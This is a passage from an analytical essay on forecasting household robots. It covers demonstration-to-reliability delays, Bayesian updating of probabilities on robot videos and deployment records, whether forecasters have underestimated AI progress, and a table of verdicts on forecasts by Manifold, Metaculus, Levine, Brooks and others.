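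Levine's estimate of 2030 for a robot housekeeper is harder to fit into the model because nobody has demonstrated the complete job. Even if somebody did so this month, adding the shortest historical delay would give a date at the end of 2032.

There are good reasons to expect shorter delays for VLAs. If every historical delay is halved, a demonstration in December 2026 would lead to dependable use between the end of 2029 and the middle of 2036, with a median in mid-2034. The 2030 date is possible, but only if the demonstration comes almost immediately and the delay is near the bottom of even this generous range.

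Progress on different chores started at different times. Physical Intelligence showed a VLA folding laundry in 2024, so developers have had two years to work on making that dependable. Cooking has barely reached that stage. Rivière and Denain found that robots had shown only fragments of the job, and even the cooking robot Zippy relied on people to peel and cut the ingredients. A robot housekeeper will be ready only when the last of its chores is dependable, so better laundry folding does little to bring that date forward. However, most of the chores could be dependable by the time somebody demonstrates the whole job, and the delay after that demonstration might then be quite short.

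### How far a demonstration should move a probability

Bayes' rule gives the right size for an update once the forecaster has judged how well the evidence separates the two outcomes. In terms of odds, it is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the milestone will be met})}{P(\text{evidence if it will not})}$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that a reliable household robot will arrive before 2030. A company then releases a video of a robot cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen. The forecaster thinks there was a 90 percent chance of seeing such a video by now if a reliable robot will arrive before 2030, and a 60 percent chance if it won't, because companies make videos either way. Such a video is 1.5 times as likely in the first case, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 1 and the probability rises to 60 percent.

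A year of records from a hundred homes, with every intervention counted, would justify a much larger update. If the chance of seeing good records by now were 40 percent in one case and 5 percent in the other, the likelihood ratio would be 8 and the probability would rise from 50 to 89 percent.

When several companies build on similar vision-language models, their videos partly show the same progress, so each additional video should count for less than the first. Three independent videos, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would move the forecaster from 50 to 77 percent. Three videos from such companies should move the forecaster less than that.

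The formula can also be used in reverse to infer how strong forecasters thought the evidence was. The passage of time alone would have left Manifold's household-robot market at about 59 percent in December 2025, but the price was 49 percent. Traders moved as if the year's news was 1.5 times as likely if the robot would miss the deadline as if it would meet it. That is a modest update for a year in which robots learned many new tasks but none came close to meeting the market's criteria.

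For the Metaculus question about a $20,000 robot, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 4.5 in favour of the robot. New skills alone would hardly justify such a large ratio, but prices were falling and new forecasters were joining too.

### Evidence that reliability could improve quickly

The strongest reason to expect a shorter delay is that developers have begun to work directly on reliability. Amin and colleagues halved failures by having π∗0.6 practice its tasks. If each round of practice did the same on Holson's tasks, four rounds would cut the failure rate from 48 percent to 3 percent. However, nobody has shown that later rounds help as much as the first, and each task needed its own practice.

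Data from working robots also helps improve the next model. When Physical Intelligence included recordings from Weave's laundry robots in its early training, repeated failures to grasp an item fell by 42 percent, alongside the halving in interventions. Physical Intelligence quotes its other partner, Ultra, as saying that each new model brings improvement, with "no signs of slowing down".

DYNA's results at the new customer's site suggest how quickly reliability might improve. The share of work that failed the quality check was 54 percent for DYNA-1 and 13 percent for DYNA-2, which came out about 15 months later, so the failure rate halved roughly every seven and a half months. If Holson's tasks improved at the same pace from December 2025, their failure rate would reach 5 percent around the end of 2027. Two numbers from one company's site are a very thin basis for a trend, and robots may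 do worse in a stranger's kitchen than in a demonstrator's. Still, one developer has reported about the speed of improvement that a forecast of 2030 requires.

Robots may also become versatile and reliable at the same time. Generalist announced in April 2026 that its GEN-1 model had reached 99 percent reliability on a range of physical skills, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). That would be evidence against the view that a robot must be either narrow or unreliable. If GEN-1 does as well in buildings that its developers have never visited, the long historical delays will be a poor guide to the future.

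General-purpose language models are also improving quickly at many robot tasks, but barely at handling cloth. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) tested four of them on 500 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 52 percent success, while the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 81 percent. The stronger pair scored 35 to 38 points higher on assembly, tool use and picking and placing, but only 3 points higher on cloth, and all four models failed to fold a towel in half. The way cloth is simulated may partly explain this. But laundry is one of the two chores that consumers most want a robot to do, so an 81 percent average is little evidence that one of these models could run a home.

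### Whether forecasters have underestimated robots too

People who forecast AI in general have mostly underestimated its progress. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic.

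Todd's own forecasts were higher than most people's but often still too low. He made five formal forecasts, none of them about robots. He expected AI to score 23 percent on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. He predicted 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94 percent by that September. Results fell within his stated ranges for the other three forecasts, which covered the length of task that AI can complete, the share of work done with AI's help, and AI companies' revenue.

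A separate Epoch AI analysis of 421 people's forecasts for 2025 also includes no robot question. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual result was 40.7 percent. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the result was $30.4 billion.

Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their own scenario of very rapid AI development and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July.

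How much of this applies to robots is debatable. VLAs start from the same kind of model that surprised forecasters, so faster progress in language models should help robots recognise objects and plan. Todd also says he was wrong to judge benchmark scores by the number of points gained, because a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. Robot forecasters could easily repeat this error. A robot whose success rate rises from 90 to 95 percent has halved its failures, just like one that improves from 52 to 76.

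But forecasts about robots have often been too optimistic. In 2016, machine learning researchers expected robots to fold laundry as fast as a shop worker by early 2022, and even Brooks thinks he was too optimistic in 2018. Todd also correctly predicted that AI would have little visible effect on the overall economy by now.

Epoch AI's analysis quotes Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The revenue figures are a counterexample for software, but a robot company has to build, deliver and repair a machine for each new customer. Todd's results are therefore a reason to move a robot forecast somewhat earlier, but by much less than a forecast about mathematics.

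### A verdict on each forecast

The verdicts below judge each change by what robots had done at the time, since most of the deadlines are still years away.

| Forecast | Change | Evidence at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers on laundry and LEGO | Almost none, 2022 to 2023 | RT-2 was better at recognising objects but bad at folding | About right |
| Manifold, household robot before 2030 | 67% to 49% during 2025, 10 points more than passing time explains | A few chores in new homes, none at the required standard | Right direction, price still high |
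| Metaculus, competent cook before 2030 | 27% to 26%, late 2024 | π0 folded laundry, but robots cooked only parts of meals | Change about right, probability high |
| Metaculus, LEGO and nappies | None clear, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | Generalist's LEGO demonstration | Too few fresh forecasts to judge |
| Metaculus, $20,000 robot before 2030 | 45% to 74%, autumn 2025 to July 2026 | Cheaper humanoids and π0.7 | Reasonable for price, too large for reliability |
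| Manifold, coffee test before 2029 | 56% to 73%, November 2025 to May 2026 | Robots had done most steps separately | Defensible for a single success |
| Holson, home robots | At least 15 years to at least six | Most of his tasks done, at 52% success | About right as an earliest date |
| Levine, robot housekeeper | None clear from 2030 | No demonstration of the whole job | Too early as a median |
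| Brooks, dexterity and homes | Later than in 2018 | Many tasks done without touch, about half the time | Sound on homes, too little change on touch |
| Goldberg, data gap | None, 2024 to January 2026 | Far less robot data than text and images | Fair then, weaker since DYNA-2 |

Manifold's January 2025 price is the most likely case of traders mistaking breadth for reliability. The price rose after a run of humanoid videos, and traders reversed much of the rise over the rest of the year. Even the December price looks high. The deadline is less than five years after π0.5's home tests in April 2025. That is shorter than any delay in the historical table, and those delays alone would put the chance below 20 percent. DYNA's rapid improvement is the best argument for a higher chance, and the roughly 30 percent implied by Metaculus' forecasters allows for that improvement.

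On the $20,000 question, the mistake would be a reader's, in quoting 74 percent as the chance of a robot that does the housework.

Brooks may have made the reverse mistake about touch, by treating poor reliability as a sign that a skill is out of reach.

Goldberg last restated his position in January 2026, seven months before Dyna Robotics announced that it had trained DYNA-2 on over a million hours of first-person video. The company equates this to 170 years of waking experience. If such video can substitute for robot recordings, the gap has shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to a factor of several hundred in about a year. The company also reports that more pretraining alone raised success on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20 percent to between 80 and 90 percent. That is a large gain from data collected without robots, but someone would still have to correct at least one attempt in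 ten.
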